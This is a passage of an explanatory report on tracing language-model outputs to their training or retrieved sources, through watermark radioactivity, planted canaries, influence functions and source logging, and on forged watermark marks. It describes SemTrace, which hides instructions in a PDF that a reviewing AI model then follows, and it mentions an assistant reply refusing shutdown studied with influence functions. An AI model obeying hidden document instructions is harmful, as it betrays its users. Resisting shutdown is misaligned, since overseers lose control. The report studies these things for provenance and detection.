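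Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They borrowed the term *radioactivity* from earlier work on images that leave a trace in any classifier trained on them. In the running example, model A's developer watermarks its answers, model B's developer trains on newsletter posts that contain some of those answers, and model B picks up a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favors.

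Running the ordinary watermark detector on model B's writing works poorly. Green lists change with the few preceding tokens (the *window*), so model B can have learned a preference only for windows that occurred in its marked training text, and most of its writing contains other windows. Sander and colleagues therefore recreate the right windows:

1. They feed marked text from model A into model B and, at every position, record the token that model B considers most likely to come next.
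2. They use the key and the window in the marked text to check whether the predicted token is green.
3. They skip any combination of window and predicted token that they have already scored, and any window that occurred earlier in the same input.
4. They compare the number of green predictions with the binomial distribution, which describes how many would be green by chance.

The result is a *p-value*, the probability that a model with no exposure to the mark would score at least as high. Because the test can use hundreds of thousands of predictions, it can detect a very small preference for green tokens. With 225,000 predictions and green lists that cover a quarter of the vocabulary, a model with no exposure would be expected to predict 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 205. A count of 57,130 would have a p-value of about one in 100,000, although it would raise the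 share of green tokens only from 25% to 25.4%.

The third step, removing repeats, is essential. Marked text is full of green tokens, and if a window occurs twice in the input, a model may predict the second continuation by copying the first. That would raise the green count even if the model had never learned from marked text. Sander and colleagues tested models trained without marked text, for which the average p-value should be 0.5. With repeats removed, the average was 0.46 when they could inspect the model's predictions and 0.42 when they had only its answers. With repeats left in, the answers-only average fell below 10^−30, which would wrongly indicate, with high confidence, that the model had been trained on marked text.

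### How much marked text the test needs

Sander and colleagues had one model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with and without a green-list watermark. They mixed watermarked and unwatermarked pairs in different proportions and used each mixture to *fine-tune* a second model, meaning to train it further on a smaller dataset. The results depend on what the tester has access to. In the table, "records" means copies of the watermarked texts that the second model's developer used.

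| What the tester has | Marked share of the fine-tuning text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions, and records | 1% | below 10^−30 |
| Only the model's answers, and records | 1% | below 10^−10 |
| The model's predictions, no records | 5% | below 10^−5 |
| The model's predictions, no records | 10% | below 10^−10 |
| Only the model's answers, no records | 10% | below 10^−5 |

A tester without records uses fresh marked text of a similar kind, because some of its windows will also have occurred in the training text. Rough records also help. When 5% of the training text was marked and the second developer had used only one in a thousand of the texts on file, the p-value was still about one in 600,000.

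A tester who can only read the model's answers needs far more text. Sander and colleagues had the suspect model write about 1.5 million tokens and kept 600,000 for scoring.

The watermark's design affects detection as much as the tester's access does. When all the training text was marked and the tester saw only the answers, the average p-value for a green list was about 10^−44 if each list depended on one preceding token, 10^−10 if it depended on two and 0.04 if it depended on four. The pattern was the same for Aaronson's rule. Longer windows repeat less often in training, so the model has less chance to learn each one. The published version of SynthID-Text uses the four preceding tokens, which suggests that it would leave only a faint trace in another model, though the experiment with these p-values scored only 30,000 tokens.

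Developers can weaken the trace without meaning to. In one experiment, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from 10^−15 to 10^−8. Testing in a different language from the training text also makes the evidence much weaker. After fine-tuning on English, the p-value was below 10^−50 for English answers, but for the other languages it ranged from about one in 60 million to about one in 130, and the latter is weak evidence by itself.

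These results are for fine-tuning, where a developer makes several passes over a modest amount of text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, studied *pretraining*, the first and much larger stage. They wanted to detect when developers train on the questions of public tests, which inflates their models' scores. They had a language model reword the questions of three tests with a green-list watermark. In one reworded question, 73% of the tokens were green. They then trained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting the reworded questions at intervals. When this raised a model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, one of the tests, by 5%, the p-value was about one in 1,000. Models that had not trained on the questions had p-values near 0.5.

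Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value there as an upper limit on the probability that the model did not train on the questions. As with the flagged newsletter posts, that probability also depends on what share of models did train on them. If only one model in 1,000 had trained on the questions, about half of the models flagged at a threshold of one in 1,000 would be false positives. This is much less of a problem in the fine-tuning experiments, where the p-values are far smaller.

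If a newspaper marked 100,000 articles of 800 words, they would come to about 107 million tokens, or 0.001% of a pretraining set of 10 trillion. The pretraining experiment replaced whole batches, each making up 0.01% of training, with the test questions. The newspaper would have far more text to score than the test questions provided, which would help, but neither study shows whether a trace survives at such a low share. The method has no realistic prospect of working for one article by one reporter.

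### Catching a model that learned from another

The strongest results come from *distillation*, in which a developer trains a student model on the output of a more capable teacher model. A company whose terms forbid this may want to prove that a rival did it. In the TextSeal study, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter teacher write out its reasoning on 5,000 mathematics problems using several watermarks. They kept the correct solutions, removed problems that the student could already solve, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on the rest.

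All three watermarks tested (TextSeal, Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text) left a clear trace in the student model. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 4 × 10^−110 when the test gave more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible, and 2 × 10^−84 when it didn't. TextSeal left the strongest trace overall, partly because the student had more usable TextSeal solutions to train on. With equal amounts of training text, Aaronson's rule left the strongest trace. Training on the teacher's watermarked solutions raised the student's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, about as much as training on unmarked solutions did.

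This was close to a best case, because every training text carried the mark and the testers had both the exact texts and the student's predictions. A company that suspects a rival of training on its model's answers may have records of the answers it sold to the rival, if it keeps them and can identify the rival's accounts. It is unlikely to have the rival's model unless the rival publishes the weights or a court orders access. The 2024 results suggest that if the company has only the rival's answers, marked text would have to make up a substantial part of the fine-tuning set for the training to be detectable.

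### When an innocent model fails the test

The binomial comparison is valid only if the predictions of a model not trained on the watermarked material are independent of the key. In a December 2025 study of post-hoc watermarking, Fernandez and colleagues identify a kind of watermark for which this condition fails, even after the tester has removed every repeat.

WaterMax leaves the model's word choices alone and selects among drafts. The model writes several versions of a short stretch of text, and the software keeps the one with the most green tokens. Suppose most language models would continue "cold and" with "overcast". If "overcast" is green in that position, a draft containing the phrase is more likely to be kept. If it is red, the software is more likely to keep a different draft, perhaps one without "cold and" at all. The finished text therefore has an unusually large number of places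 where the obvious next word is green. A model that resembles the one that wrote the text will predict those obvious words, and so predict green tokens more often than chance, even if it has never learned from any marked text.

An ordinary green-list watermark doesn't cause this. The software raises the odds of green tokens only after "cold and" has been written, so the colour of "overcast" doesn't affect whether "cold and" appears.

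Fernandez and colleagues confirmed the difference by rewording 300 excerpts from Dickens under each scheme and testing a model that had not been trained on them, using about 100,000 tokens. The p-value was 0.93 for a green list and one in a million for WaterMax. A very small bias would be enough to produce the WaterMax result. If half the vocabulary was green and all 100,000 tokens counted, the model would reach that p-value by producing green tokens only 50.75% of the time.

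The remedy is to use marks that act on one token at a time, and Fernandez and colleagues rule out WaterMax for this purpose. A third variant, beam search, calls for some caution because it also discards text based on the words that follow, which might create a similar bias. It passed the same test with a p-value of 0.76, but the TextSeal distillation test scored 14 to 22 times as many tokens, enough to detect a bias about a quarter as large as that test could.

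Large tests also magnify flaws in the key. A key may happen to favour common word combinations, so that 50.5% of the tokens in ordinary text are green. Nobody would notice this in a 200-token answer, but over a million tokens it amounts to 5,000 extra green tokens, ten standard deviations above the expected number. Fernandez and colleagues therefore try many keys on ordinary text before choosing one.

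A tester can look for both problems by running the same marked text through models that can't have learned from it, such as models released before the text existed. If the test flags those models too, it is faulty. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses models trained without the marked data to establish what chance results look like. Other models are a useful check on a watermark test because any model not trained on the marked text should give a chance result, but they are a poor stand-in in a membership test because each may react differently to the same article.

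### Planting something in the text

A publisher can also plant a signal specifically to find it in a model later. This has to happen before publication, so it doesn't help with articles that are already online.

The simplest signal is a random string. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the site ranks the real number among others it could have drawn by the model's loss on each, lowest first. If the model never learned from the article, the number could not have influenced it, so the real number is equally likely to have any rank. Among 1,000 numbers, it would be in the top ten at most 1% of the time. If the site accepts a rank in the top k of n as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most k/n, regardless of the model or how it was trained.

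The guarantee holds only if the publisher draws the string at random and the string doesn't spread to other pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code, where only crawlers will find it. *Copyright traps*, an earlier proposal, rest on the same idea, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the traps' designers don't rank the alternatives or show how to limit false positives. In practice, a developer who extracts only the visible text never collects a hidden string, and one who collects it may filter it out as junk. The test also needs the model's loss, which many commercial services don't reveal.

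Marks in the wording are harder to filter out. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, pick 250 pairs of fairly common words at random and have a language model make small edits so that the two words of each pair occur together more often. To test a model, they ask it for 20,000 quiz questions and check whether the chosen pairs occur together more often than the pairs they didn't choose. If 2% of all possible pairs occurred together unusually often in the model's answers, about 5 of the 250 chosen pairs would do so by chance, and the probability of finding 15 or more would be about one in 5,000. As with the random number, the guarantee comes from the publisher's random choice of pairs.

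Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on marked versions of three tests, with five runs for each combination. At a 5% threshold, they detected the marks in 58 of 60 runs. When the tester could see only the model's answers, a watermark based on SynthID-Text succeeded in 36 runs and a green list in 10. When the tester had access to the model's predictions, the green list was much stronger on the larger models but inconsistent on the smaller ones.

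STAMP, another recent method, uses several rewordings of the same material. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the publisher releases one watermarked version, keeps others private, and later checks whether a model predicts the released one more easily. They found that it can flag models that never trained on the material more often than its stated error rate allows. It also seems open to Zhang and colleagues' objection about drafts, since other sites can quote the released wording but not the private ones.

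*SemTrace* relies on a planted instruction, and its detector checks which of two facts a text implies. In its test case, a conference wants to know whether a reviewer had an AI model write a review. The conference chooses one fact from each of twelve pairs taken from the submitted paper, then adds invisible text to the PDF asking the model to mention those facts at set points in the review. The test caught all the reviews based on marked copies in one collection of papers and 98% in another, with no false positives in the sample. After a second model paraphrased the reviews, detection fell to 68% and 92% respectively.

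This is evidence that a model was reading the marked copy while it wrote, not that the model was trained on it. A hidden instruction works on a model that is reading the document, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on the same PDF months earlier to follow it. The results for reading also come from only one model, which wrote to a fixed review format, and a model that ignores hidden instructions would leave no signal.

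| Method | Before publication | What the tester needs later |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Nothing | A prompt that makes the model reproduce a long passage |
| Membership test | Nothing | The model's loss, and models that never learned from the text |
| Random string | Draw a string at random, record it and insert it | The model's loss on the string and its alternatives |
| Watermarked rewording | Reword the text with a secret key | The model's predictions, or a large number of its answers |
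| Word pairs | Choose pairs at random and edit the text | About 20,000 answers |
| STAMP | Write several rewordings and release one | The model's loss on each version |
| *SemTrace* | Prepare pairs of facts and hide an instruction | One text that the model may have written from the document |

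## Linking one model output to its training sources

A radioactivity test can show that a model learned from watermarked text, but not which of its answers depend on that text. Suppose model A tells the resident that the water board skipped its lead tests for three years, and the reporter says the answer came from the article. The reporter could mean any of three things. *Resemblance* means the answer and the article share wording or meaning. *Presence* means the article was in model A's training data. *Dependence* means model A would have answered differently if its developer had trained it without the article.

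An output can resemble a source that the developer never collected, or one that was collected but that the output doesn't depend on. A rival's later story, for example, may resemble the answer even though the developer never collected it. Claims for payment or blame usually assume that the output depends on the source, but the evidence is usually of resemblance.

Suppose ten thousand training documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and a model needs to read this fact 50 times to learn it. The developer could remove any 9,950 of the documents and the model would still answer "Warsaw". The answer depends on the documents as a group but not on any single one. A scheme that paid each author according to how the answer changes when their document is removed would therefore pay all ten thousand nothing. An equal split would give each author a ten-thousandth of the fee, but that is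 a decision about fairness and doesn't measure influence.

Suppose a 50-token sentence appears only in the reporter's article. If model A reproduces it without searching the web, that is extraction, and resemblance, presence and dependence almost certainly all hold. But if ten aggregators had copied the article, removing any one copy would leave ten others. Content identifiers can group the copies so that an investigator can ask what would change if all of them were removed.

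### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that looks for an answer's exact wording in the training data. It covers the complete training data of three language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. For one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool relies on infini-gram, a search engine that stores a *suffix array*. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to the end. The text "the board skipped the tests" has five suffixes, which in alphabetical order are:

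1. board skipped the tests
2. skipped the tests
3. tests
4. the board skipped the tests
5. the tests

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the two suffixes that begin with "the" are together at the end. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the check on that half. Each step halves the number of entries left to search, so a list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

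The search also finds partial matches when the full phrase isn't there. For example, "The board skipped the audit" would belong between the third and fourth entries. It shares no words with the third entry and four words with the fourth, so its longest match is "the board skipped the". The software can therefore use a single search to find the longest match starting at any position in an answer.

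OLMoTrace processes an answer as follows:

1. It finds the longest match from every position and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long matches with unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
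4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It uses the BM25 word search to rank the documents by how well they fit the question and the answer.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each document's relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 45% of the top five documents scored 0 or 1, so a document can contain a phrase from the answer but have little to do with the answer's subject.

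If a long passage in the output appears in only one training document, OLMoTrace should find that document. If ten thousand documents state a fact in the same words, OLMoTrace shows the user ten of them, picked at random. Any of the ten might help the user check the fact, but they are no more likely than the other 9,990 to have influenced the answer.

Liu and colleagues call verbatim matching the most direct connection between a model's output and its training data, and they assume that documents with the same wording are likely to have influenced the answer. But they warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as supporting evidence or citations for it. Because their tool has the full training data, it can show that a document resembles the output and was in that data, which is more than an outsider can usually show.

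Exact matching also loses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match. The remaining fragments are short and appear in many documents, so the true source no longer ranks first.

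### Influence functions

The direct way to test dependence is to train the model again without the document, which is far too expensive to do for each document in a large collection. *Influence functions*, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate the result from the finished model. They use *gradients*. A text's gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, which shows how the model's loss on the text would change if that weight increased slightly. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. The estimate is

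influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with firmness 1 and 4, and the answer's gradient is (2, 4). A document with the gradient (3, 1) has an influence of 2 × 3 / 1 + 4 × 1 / 4 = 7. A document with the gradient (−2, 4) has an influence of −4 + 4 = 0, because the contributions from the two weights cancel. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

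In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was spread over many training texts. In one test, they examined a reply in which an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers could search only part of the training data, and they caution that for neural networks the estimates poorly match the effect of retraining and instead approximate a smaller adjustment around the finished weights.

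Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions don't work in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether training had converged. They also object, more fundamentally, that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

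Google DeepMind ran the first search of this kind to cover a large model's whole pretraining set. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text divided into 365 million passages. The search method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to a standard length, so that long passages don't dominate the results. The index takes up 87 terabytes.

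Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two ordinary text searches on 5,415 facts, such as the city where someone died. They used a second model to judge whether each method's top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
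|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The passages that state a fact often affect the answer less than other passages do. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. When the question was which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, TrackStar's top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the question was which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, the top passage was a biography of an American professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have based its answer on the first name. Some results were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac.

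The second measure favours TrackStar, because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients and an extra training step moves the weights along a gradient. It also measures what a passage would add to a finished model, rather than what the model would lack without it. A passage about Warsaw would add almost nothing to a model already trained on the fact ten thousand times. Even so, the mismatch is a problem for any scheme that pays authors by influence, because the scheme would pay the orchestra's record label for a fact about Munich.

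### When many documents state the same fact

For facts that appeared in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. The share dropped for facts that appeared in 10,000 passages or more. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous questions, and partly to the model having learned these facts so early that the final gradients are small.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition directly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value, so the documents describing each fact were its only possible source. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured how many of the right documents each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents rose, the score of TRAK, a gradient method, fell from about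 90% to below 10%, and the score of the method Grosse and colleagues had used fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 scored well throughout, but its task was easy because each invented function had a unique name.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss function. Its gradient for each token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If p is 99%, the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its full size, so the words the model has learned best have little effect on the result. They removed this factor and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens instead of all of them. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share of correct documents rose from 1% to 100%. Across methods and settings, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

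The repair helps find the documents that state a repeated fact. But if 50 documents state it, the other 49 could replace any one of them, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that the answer depended on a particular document.

Removing a whole group of documents is a better test of dependence. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts they tested fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their filters probably missed some sentences, but a model can also guess a fact from related ones. A model may therefore give the same answer even if every document that states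 it is removed from the training data.

The first model answered correctly on 261 facts that the second got wrong, so the removed sentences did make a difference. Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. Only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned one. Some of the 66% may be real causes, since the researchers had also removed many sentences of this kind. Others look like side effects of the method. For example, the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23." scored highly because scaling to a standard length gives extra weight to a name in a very short sentence. The models were small and each was trained only once, but the researchers' warning that influence scores could lead to unfair payment or unwarranted blame seems justified.

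Estimates can be more consistent when the collection is very small. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC, which tracks a document's effect throughout training, on 236 documents that included Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all advocates' edits in each of five training runs. For general questions about the same subjects, about half were, as expected by chance. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it doesn't scale well to many questions.

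### A separate key for each source

Watermarks could in principle make these estimates unnecessary. If every publisher marked its text with its own key, and the marks carried over into a model's answers, a detector could try each key on an answer to identify whose text the answer drew on.

The closest working system is WASA, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*. The company that runs the model gives each data provider a code and inserts it into that provider's most distinctive sentences. Each code is ten invisible characters drawn from a set of six, which allows about 60 million codes. The model learns to write the right provider's code along with its text. Wang and colleagues used research papers and treated each academic field as a provider.

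| Providers | Right provider named first | Right provider in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 99% |
| 25 | 72% | 97% |
| 50 | 63% | 90% |

Accuracy falls long before the codes run out. Most errors were valid codes for the wrong provider, and they tended to occur when a text had features of several providers' material. Anyone can delete the invisible characters, but the company can have the model produce the code again from the cleaned text, with only slightly lower accuracy.

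WASA, however, measures a form of resemblance rather than dependence, because Wang and colleagues define the source as the provider whose training data the output correlates with most. The system also assumes that each text has one source and that each provider has plenty of distinctive material, so it couldn't trace an answer to one article. It works only if the company running the model cooperates.

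A publisher that marks its own wording doesn't need that cooperation, but testing many keys makes false matches much more likely. If a million publishers each have a key and the detector tests each at a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked answer will match about 10,000 of them. To keep the chance of *any* false match at 1%, the threshold for each key has to be

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

or one in a hundred million. That raises the required z-score from 2.3 to 5.6, so the detector needs about six times as much text.

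Text that carries a full-strength watermark can still reach the stricter threshold at a practical length. With a green list that covers half the vocabulary and 65% green tokens, the average passage would reach it at about 350 tokens instead of 60. But a model that has merely learned from marked text has a far weaker preference for green tokens. If 50.5% of its tokens were green, a 400-token answer would have on average two more green tokens than the 200 expected by chance, while chance typically shifts the count by ten. The average text would reach the threshold only at about 315,000 tokens. That much output may be enough to show that the model learned from a publisher's text, but it can't link a single answer to a source.

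Longer answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the preference can appear wherever the same few preceding tokens occur, whether or not the text concerns the facts in the article. The newspaper's key could be detected in a cake recipe, and an answer about the lead tests might show no sign of it.

Published multi-key experiments have used far fewer than a million keys. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) marked half of a model's training texts with one key and half with another. The model's output carried both marks, each weaker than when one key covered all the texts, and a detector would have to test for both. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) taught one model up to four keys and detected them in 200-token passages. But each prompt began with a special token that determined which key the model used, and ordinary questions don't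 include one.

*MarkTune* (2025) tested ten wrong keys on text marked with another key, and the false match rate stayed close to the intended 1%. This suggests that keys don't interfere with each other at that threshold. Confirming a rate of one in a hundred million would take hundreds of millions of tests or more.

### Answers that log their sources

Some AI systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents, puts the best passages into the model's prompt and asks the model to answer from them. The system can record these passages, so the developer doesn't have to work backwards from the answer to find them.

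O'Reilly Answers is a service that answers questions from subscribers to the technology publisher O'Reilly's online library. According to *The New O'Reilly Answers*, O'Reilly's partner Miso split every book into passages and recorded the title, chapter and section of each. When a subscriber asks a question, a chain of models built on Llama 3 finds relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. If it can't find any to cite, it replies "I don't know". O'Reilly says the system's records show how much each cited author contributed, and that it pays royalties accordingly.

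O'Reilly said in a June 2024 press release that contributors are paid for any response that draws on their work. According to DW Innovation, the company calculates a percentage for each author in each answer. Miso's chief executive told Twipe, a publishing technology company, that a reader may get what they need from a book without opening it, so the old royalty rules would pay its author nothing. One Man and His Blog's *O’Reilly Media* (2025), notes from a conference panel, reports that subscribers now use more of the library's titles. All of these accounts rest on what O'Reilly and Miso say about their own product. They are good evidence that the royalty system exists, but weaker evidence that the percentages are fair.

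The log records which passages the system supplied to the model, but not which ones the model used. Suppose a subscriber asks how to sort a list in Python, and the system retrieves passages from two books. Llama 3 very probably learned how to do this in training, and might have given the same answer without the passages. A royalty based on the log would still pay both authors, while the people who wrote the pages that Llama 3 learned from would get nothing.

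Testing whether a model used a retrieved passage takes much less computation than testing whether it used a piece of training data, because a developer can remove the passage and ask again without retraining the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures how retrieved passages, users' suggestions, search results and other AI systems' answers influence a model's answer. It then trains the model to name the items whose removal would have changed its answer. Repetition complicates this test, as it does with training data. If three passages explain the same sorting function, removing any one of them may not change the answer, so the developer would also have to try removing them together.

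A publisher may reasonably decide to pay for supply anyway, because a log is easy to audit and authors can agree to the rule in advance. Tim O'Reilly, the company's founder, goes further in his 2025 essay *Copyright-Aware AI*, arguing that if his company can track usage and pay royalties with its limited resources, OpenAI could too. That is plausible when ChatGPT searches the web, because the system could log the pages it reads. When it answers from its weights alone, there are no passages to log, and OpenAI would have to rely on the matching and influence methods, which work poorly for repeated facts.

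## Forgery, false matches and who may run the check

A service that logs its sources as it answers can show the log. Anyone else has to test the text afterwards and decide how much to trust a positive result.

### What a hit is worth

Suppose a watermark detector has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, roughly what OpenAI reported for 200-token passages on psychology. A marked post is then 80 times as likely as an unmarked one to produce a hit, so a hit makes the odds that a post is marked 80 times as high. The odds before the check depend on how common marked posts are.

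| Posts that carry the mark | Odds before the test | Odds after a hit | Hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 1 to 9 | 80 to 9 | 90% |
| One in 100 | 1 to 99 | 80 to 99 | 45% |
| One in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 80 to 999 | 7% |

If only one contributor in a hundred pasted in text from a watermarked chatbot, a newsletter editor who acted on every hit would be wrong slightly more often than right. With a stricter threshold that lowered the false positive rate to 0.1%, 84% of hits would be right, but the detection rate would fall to about 53%, assuming scores vary from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 1.

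The same weak test can measure a whole collection very well. Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to this than to judging single items, and compare it to testing a town's wastewater for a disease. Suppose the detector flags 179 of 10,000 posts. About 99 would be false positives, and the other 80 would be the 80% of marked posts that the detector catches, so about 100 posts, or 1%, carry a mark. Chance would typically shift that estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points. The editor would know how much marked text the newsletter prints without knowing which posts contain it. Editing the text lowers the detection rate, so the estimate would probably be too low.

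Even a correct match doesn't show that the text is unchanged. Anthropic warns that someone may have modified marked text, quoted part of it or combined it with other material since Claude processed it.

### Chance matches in a large registry

A registry has a different kind of false positive, in which two unrelated items happen to have similar codes. The probability that two random 64-bit codes differ at 10 or fewer positions is

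P = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁸

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 64. That is one pair in a hundred million. In a registry of a billion entries, each lookup would return about ten unrelated items, along with any real copy.

With a cut-off of three bits, only about one lookup in 400,000 would return an unrelated item, but the stricter cut-off misses more copies. Even the looser cut-off would usually fail to match the two error-ridden scans of a 1950 book, which would differ at about 12 bits. Longer codes are a better remedy. A cut-off of 40 bits in a 256-bit code allows the same proportion of differences as 10 in 64, but two random codes would fall within it only about once in 10³⁰ pairs.

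Real codes aren't random, because the items they come from share features. Many outdoor photographs have a bright sky above a darker foreground, and a perceptual hash records broad patterns of light and dark. Suppose unrelated pictures agree on each bit 55% of the time instead of 50%. The chance that two 64-bit codes differ at 10 or fewer positions then rises to about one in 1.6 million, and a lookup in a billion entries returns about 630 unrelated pictures. Longer codes would remove nearly all of these too, but they wouldn't separate items that are alike, such as two tourists' photographs of the same harbour or two reporters' independent accounts of one meeting.

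A registry's operator has to measure the false match rate by looking up items that it knows are not in the collection. Three million such lookups without a false match would give about 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. A rate measured on news photographs wouldn't necessarily hold for scanned contracts.

### Forged marks and false claims

Chance errors are rare and fall at random. A forger picks the text and the victim.

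One kind of forgery reproduces a provider's mark on text that its model never wrote. Puccetti cites work by Jovanović and colleagues, who sent a watermarked model many queries and worked out enough of the pattern to reproduce it elsewhere. The same knowledge made the mark easier to remove. Forgery is harder when the green list depends on more preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a scheme that uses one preceding token has 100,000 lists, and the lists for a few thousand common tokens would cover most ordinary prose. A scheme that uses four preceding tokens has 10²⁰ possible contexts. Shorter windows make a mark more resistant to editing but also easier to imitate.

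A forged mark could make a provider look responsible for a libel, or make a human author look like a chatbot user. The second deception may not need forgery, because a genuine mark would work. A water board official who wanted to discredit the reporter could have model A reword the article, publish the result under the reporter's name, and invite people to test it. The newspaper's best reply would be a signed and timestamped declaration for its own version, made before the reworded one appeared.

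*Piggyback spoofing* alters text that a model did write. Suppose model A tells the resident, in a 400-token answer, that the water is unsafe for infants. Under a scheme that looks at one preceding token, 260 of the tokens are green, which gives a z-score of 6.0. If someone changes "unsafe" to "safe", the edit affects the scores of only two tokens, and the expected z-score falls to 5.97. The detector still attributes the answer to model A, and a reader could take that as proof that model A called the water safe.

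Content identifiers are open to a simpler fraud, because anyone with a copy can compute the code. Suppose the aggregator registers the water board story an hour after publication and declares itself the owner. The code is correct, the signature is valid, and the timestamp is earlier than on any declaration the newspaper files later. But a timestamp shows only that the signer had the text by then. The newspaper can protect new articles by registering them before publication, but that doesn't help with its archive, where the order of registration doesn't show who wrote what. A registry that accepts rival declarations for the same code would at least show that ownership is disputed.

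A forger can also try to make a doctored picture match someone else's record. Exact hashes prevent this, but similarity hashes don't. The algorithm is public, so a forger can keep adjusting the picture in private until its code is close to that of a registered one. Random changes would come within ten bits of a 64-bit code about once in a hundred million tries, which is feasible for a computer, and a search guided by the algorithm would need far fewer. This is another reason for a registry to compare the items themselves before it reports a match.

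### One signal that lasts and one that breaks

Susser and colleagues point out that a digital signature should fail if anyone alters the document, while an AI watermark should survive alterations. Puccetti similarly concludes that robust text watermarks are open to forgery and unforgeable ones are easy to remove. Adding signed metadata to a watermarked file doesn't fully prevent forgery, because a forger can delete the metadata and change the text, leaving a watermark that still attributes the altered text to the original source.

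Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, propose putting a robust signal and a fragile one into the same words. Their scheme, Cocktail, runs a 30-round tournament like SynthID-Text's and divides the rounds between two keys. Scores in the *robust* rounds depend on the candidate token and the one before it, so an edit damages only two scores. Scores in the *fragile* rounds depend on the candidate and all the text before it, so a single edit turns every later fragile score into noise.

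The detector computes a z-score for each signal and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Intact:** both scores are high.
- **Tampered:** the robust score is high and the fragile score is low.
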